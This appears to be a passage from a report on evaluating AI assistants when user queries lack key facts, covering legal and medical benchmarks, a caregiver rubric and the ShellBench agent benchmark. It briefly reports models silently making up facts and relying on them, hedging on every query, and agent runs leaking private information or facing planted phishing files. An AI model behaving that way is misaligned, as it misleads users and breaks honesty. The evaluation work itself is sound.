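| Switch | Selects which of several rules applies | The state, which sets the deadline |
| Gating | Decides whether a body of rules applies at all | Whether the tenant rented a home or business premises |
| Fatal prerequisite | Blocks the claim if unmet, however strong the rest is | In Texas, whether the tenant gave the landlord a forwarding address in writing |

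The benchmark scores how well a model identifies what is missing. Precision, P, is the share of the elements it names that really are missing. Recall, R, is the share of the missing elements that it names. F2 combines them:

F2 = 5PR ÷ (4P + R)

The same formula in counts shows why it favours recall:

F2 = 5 × found ÷ (5 × found + 4 × missed + false alarms)

The metric's denominator gives one missed element the same weight as four false alarms. This suits legal advice, because overlooking a deadline can lose the user their case, while a needless question takes them only a minute to answer.

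Suppose attorneys mark the three facts in the table as missing from the deposit question, and three models reply. The more familiar F1 score, which weighs precision and recall equally, is included for comparison.

| Reply | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only the state | 100% | 33% | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Names the state and the forwarding address, plus two irrelevant facts | 50% | 67% | 0.57 | 0.63 |
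| Lists ten facts, including all three | 30% | 100% | 0.46 | 0.68 |

The third reply gets the highest F2, even though the tenant has to read through seven irrelevant points to find the three that matter. A high F2 is good evidence that a model misses little, but it doesn't show that its replies are pleasant or even practical to use.

*InsufficiencyBench* tested ten frontier models, and none scored above 0.46 on F2. Their median recall was 0.44. If F2 is calculated from overall precision and recall, a model with that recall can't score above 0.50, even if everything it names is missing. An F2 of 0.46 could come from a model that names 41% of the missing elements with no false alarms, or from one that names all of them but also raises so many false alarms that only 15% of the elements it names are missing.

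Some models hedged on complete and deficient queries alike, while others made up facts and relied on them without saying so. No model both qualified its answers to the deficient queries and answered the complete ones directly.

F2 does little to penalize indiscriminate hedging. If every deficient query lacked exactly one of the eight kinds of element, and naming the right kind earned full credit, a model that always listed all eight would score 0.42, close to the best real result, without any legal judgement. Also counting false alarms on the 58 complete queries would lower the score to 0.33. Evaluators who use F2 should therefore report separately how often a model answers complete queries directly.

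The benchmark is also small for the number of legal areas it covers. The margin of error on a model's recall would be about ±8 percentage points if the 144 variants were independent, and could approach ±13 if variants of the same base query tended to succeed or fail together. The benchmark is large enough to show that models miss many important facts, but about ten base queries for each area of law are too few to show which areas are hardest.

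Research on Chinese civil law found a similar pattern. *LexPilot* (2026) gave three models laypeople's questions that lacked essential details. The models explicitly told users about the gaps only 4.2–7.3% of the time. They predicted the verdict outright in 34.4–41.3% of cases and gave generic advice that ignored the gaps in another 19.7–32.0%. These figures aren't comparable with a recall of 0.44, because they are percentages of replies, while recall is calculated over missing elements.

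Evaluators need to score a model's questions separately from its advice. In *DLawBench* (2026), which tests legal consultations over several turns, GLM-5.1 covered 77% of the relevant facts in its final memo but scored only 36% for inquiry, which measures follow-up questions and checks. A client may volunteer much of the story, so a memo can be fairly complete even after poor questioning. GLM-5.1 scored 33% for resolving the legal issues.

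*PLawBench* (2026) examined 183 low-scoring answers from public legal consultations. GPT-5.2's follow-up questions tended to drift from the key facts, and Gemini 3.0's questions had too little legal basis when the evidence was complicated. A useful criterion would therefore require each question's answer to settle a particular legal point. "Can you tell me more about your landlord?" would fail, while "Did you give your landlord your new address in writing?" would pass.

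*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) sensibly argues that people without a lawyer may omit important facts because they don't know which ones matter. But it misreports a finding by Yang and colleagues as showing that models silently assume values for omitted facts 41.1% of the time. In the original study, 41.1% was the share of cases in which models met an unstated requirement almost every time, so it measures successful guessing.

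Legal experts also decide how strict the scoring should be. For Vals AI's legal research benchmark, practising lawyers write and review rubrics that contain only what a correct answer must include. An answer passes on the main score only if it meets every item. A well-written answer therefore fails if it misses a required legal point, but questions with long rubrics are much harder to pass. A model with a 95% chance of meeting each item, independently of the others, would pass about 60% of questions with ten items and 20% of those with 31, the longest rubric in the set.

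### Medical advice with real people involved

Legal benchmarks score a model's answers, but a good answer helps only if the person understands and uses it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared models working alone with members of the public using the same models.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each, rated on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider. The researchers combined the four lists into a reference list and counted a response as correct if it named at least one condition on it.

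The 1,298 UK participants imagined having the symptoms described in a scenario. The study randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they normally used at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group produced 600 responses. In a separate test, GPT-4o played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
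|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| GPT-4o as the patient, using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People without an assigned model chose the right course of action about as often as people with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher. Testing the models alone would have made them look very helpful for diagnosis.

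The transcripts explain much of the gap. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, depending on the model, roughly 26 points lower than when they saw the whole scenario. Participants then lost more than 30 further points by leaving the relevant condition out of their final answers. Better clarifying questions would mainly reduce the first loss.

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Participants were not good at picking out the correct ones, since only 38.7% of the conditions they finally listed were correct. To reduce this problem, a model has to make its best suggestion stand out. A rubric that only checks whether the right condition appears somewhere in the conversation would miss the problem.

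Bean and colleagues also read 30 conversations closely. They recorded whether the first message contained enough information, whether the whole conversation did, whether the model's suggestions were accurate, and whether the user followed them. Evaluators in any field could record the same four things. In 16 conversations, the first message gave only part of the information needed, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later.

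Small differences in wording could also have serious effects. Two users described very similar symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One model reply correctly recommended emergency care, while the other told the user to lie down in a dark room.

Neither the exam questions nor the simulated patients predicted these problems. The models usually passed a set of 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20%. When GPT-4o played the patient, it was more successful and more consistent than real people. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, its ten attempts at choosing a course of action were either all correct or all wrong.

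The participants used the models between August and October 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how accurate current models are. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether real users will benefit. The scenarios were also easier to grade than many real cases, because the doctors rewrote them until they agreed. A participant reading about a headache also can't check whether their neck is stiff, as a real patient could. For evaluators, the most useful part of the study is its comparison of the same model with and without a person, which they can repeat with any new model.

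### Criteria for people who care for someone else

Some medical questions come from caregivers. A daughter who asks how to stop her father from wandering at night leaves out details of his dementia and her own exhaustion, and a good answer may depend on both. *RubRIX* (Goel, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a rubric for evaluating answers to such caregivers.

They started with 152 questions, 65 of them written by clinicians on the team, and looked for problems in models' answers. They grouped these problems using a theory of care ethics, tried the resulting rubric on more answers and revised it with the clinicians. The final version has 29 yes-or-no questions in five categories:

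| Risk | Example of a bad answer |
|---|---|
| Inattention | Briefly acknowledges distress, then gives a general overview of dementia |
| Bias and stigma | Treats people with dementia like children |
| Inaccurate information | Tells a caregiver that stopping a medicine suddenly is harmless |
| Uncritical affirmation | Supports a harmful way of coping |
| Epistemic arrogance | States that one behaviour definitely means late-stage dementia |

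The last category is especially relevant to vague prompts, since a description of one behaviour usually isn't enough to determine the stage of the disease. General accuracy criteria might catch a wrong assumption about the stage, but they would probably miss inattention.

A judge model, GPT-5 nano, answers the 29 questions, and the score is the share of questions that reveal a risk. This gives every risk the same weight. An answer that tells someone to suddenly stop a medicine but has no other fault scores 1/29, or 0.03, while one with three tone faults scores 0.10, which is worse. A medical evaluator should give dangerous errors more weight or fail any answer that contains one.

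Goel and colleagues collected more than 20,000 posts from online forums for caregivers and had six models answer them. When the models revised their answers using feedback based on a rubric, the number of risks fell by 45–98% after one round. Because the same rubric guided the revisions and measured the improvement, part of that drop may only reflect the models' ability to follow a checklist. However, clinicians who reviewed revised answers did find them safer and more appropriate.

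The posts had to be longer than 150 characters and have comments or upvotes. The length requirement removed the shortest questions, which often leave out the most information. An evaluator testing how models handle messages like "Dad won't eat, what do I do" would have to add them back.

### When the missing context is in the user's files

An assistant with access to someone's email and calendar may not need to ask about missing details. ShellBench, launched on 24 November 2026 by the non-profit OpenClaw Foundation and its partners, requires the agent to find missing context in the files supplied with each request instead of asking for it. The median request has 43 words and comes with 188 files, such as emails, receipts and saved web pages (Koc, 2026, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*). Some files are out of date or contradict each other, and some contain phishing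 attempts.

In one task, the user wants a dinner spot for a friend that evening. The request mentions a budget without giving the amount, and it doesn't include who else is coming or what they can eat. One restaurant is open according to a saved web page, but it has a private event according to an email. Another has a table at a branch that is too far away. A chat message mentions a guest who can't eat shellfish. The agent has to choose a place that suits everyone, explain why the places that nearly fit won't work, and name the files it used to determine the budget and timing.

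*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) derives its 100 tasks from about 10.5 million requests to personal assistants. Software grouped similar requests, and a model checked the 250 largest groups and described a typical scenario for each of the 233 that made sense. Developers then built the files and wrote the tasks. Two people reviewed each set of files, and two senior reviewers had to approve each finished task. The topics are therefore realistic, but the requests aren't in users' own words. The dinner request, for example, specifies the folder for the answer, which few people would do.

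Ninety tasks have rubrics, with 340 criteria for correctness and 381 for safety, such as keeping private information out of a reply. The other ten have automatic tests. As in the legal research benchmark, an answer has to meet every criterion to pass.

The launch results cover 12 models and 53,100 runs. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, at 62.5%. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 15.7% of runs failed at least one safety criterion. In December, Koc and colleagues extended the study to 19 models and 84,600 runs, and the share failing a safety criterion rose to 17.1%. The overall rate depends on which models are tested, since the rates for individual models ranged from 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 26.1% for GLM-5.3 Flash.

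An agent can fail a safety criterion without doing anything dangerous. In one task, 76% of runs failed because the plan didn't properly account for a child's school pickup. An agent could fail that criterion just by not mentioning the pickup. That omission is serious for a parent who relies on the plan, but it differs from sending private information to a stranger, so evaluators should report the two separately.

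An agent can also make a good decision and still fail the task. In the launch results, 522 of 531 runs chose the right restaurant, but only 152 met every criterion. Another 331 failed only because they didn't name the required files. That criterion is fair because the user had asked for the files, but the 29% pass rate badly understates how often the agents chose the right restaurant. Evaluators who want to measure how well agents find missing context would do better to report the choice of restaurant separately.

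The results also depend on the harness, the software around the model that determines how it reads files and takes actions. The figures below are pass rates in percent.

| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 55.4 | 64.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 60.0 |

GPT-6 Astra's score varies by nearly 10 points. It leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi but trails it by 7.6 in Claude Code. Among all the models that ran in every harness, the choice of model mattered far more than the harness. Among the five best models, model and harness mattered about equally. Someone choosing between leading models should therefore test them in the harness they plan to use.

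The judge model, GPT-6.1 Sol, is also one of the models under test and came third. To check its verdicts, Koc and colleagues had people assess a sample without first seeing what the judge had decided. The judge agreed with people on 250 of 278 criteria, with a kappa of 0.75. But people confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures in the sample, and they found safety failures in 3 of the 84 cases that the judge had passed. Since passes are much more common than failures overall, the true rate of safety failures could be higher or lower than the published one.

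Requiring a task to pass every criterion also magnifies the effect of the judge's errors. People would have failed 12 of the 198 criteria that the judge passed, or 6%. If errors were independent and equally likely on every criterion, people would have failed at least one criterion in about 39% of the eight-criterion tasks that the judge passed. That figure is likely too high because real errors probably cluster on a few disputed criteria, but the researchers didn't compare the judge's verdicts on whole tasks with people's.

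*MyPCBench* tests agents on 184 tasks on a simulated computer, where 17 web applications contain the accounts and history of one fictional person, Michael Scott from *The Office*. Using one detailed person makes the files consistent with each other, but the results can't show whether an agent would also serve someone with a different income, family or way of organising their email.

### What each field can borrow

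| | Law | Medicine | Everyday assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | Practising lawyers, guided by legal rules | Doctors, or clinicians working with researchers | Task developers, with other people reviewing the tasks |
| Who or what has the missing fact | The user, who may not know it matters | The patient or caregiver, who may not know it matters | Usually the user's files |
| Whether the model can ask | Yes, and it often should | Yes, but in an emergency it should first tell the person to get help | Sometimes, after checking the files |
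| Costliest error | A confident answer under the wrong rule, or a missed deadline | Telling someone to wait when they need urgent care | An action the user can't undo, or a leak of private information |

Tests of everyday assistants could use deficient variants, as tests in law do. In ShellBench, nearly every run chose the right restaurant, but the results don't show which files led the agent to it. An evaluator could delete the email about the private event and rerun the dinner task. An agent that still ruled out that restaurant because of a private event would be making up its reason. The evaluator could also delete every file that mentions the budget and check whether the agent states an assumption or asks.

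Legal evaluators could borrow Bean and colleagues' comparison by giving members of the public a scenario about a withheld deposit, letting them consult a model, and asking what they would do next and by what date. This would show whether participants say which state the tenant lives in without being asked, and whether they understand an answer that depends on it. Paying 1,298 participants £2.25 each would cost about £2,900, plus recruitment fees and the experts' time.

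Tests in law and medicine could also use a cluttered workspace. A tenant may have the lease in their email, and a patient may have a list of medicines on their phone. Asking which state the flat is in wastes the user's time if the model can read the lease, but is essential if it can't. A success criterion should therefore specify what the model had access to, for example "finds the state in the lease, or asks for it if there is no lease".

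ShellBench's separate safety criteria would also be useful in law and medicine. In the December results, 11.2% of the runs that met every correctness criterion still failed a safety criterion. A legal answer could state the right deadline but advise the tenant to stop paying rent on their new flat, and a medical answer could name the right condition but recommend a dangerous dose. EverydayBench sets a minimum score for each part of the work, which is another way to stop a good average from hiding such an error.
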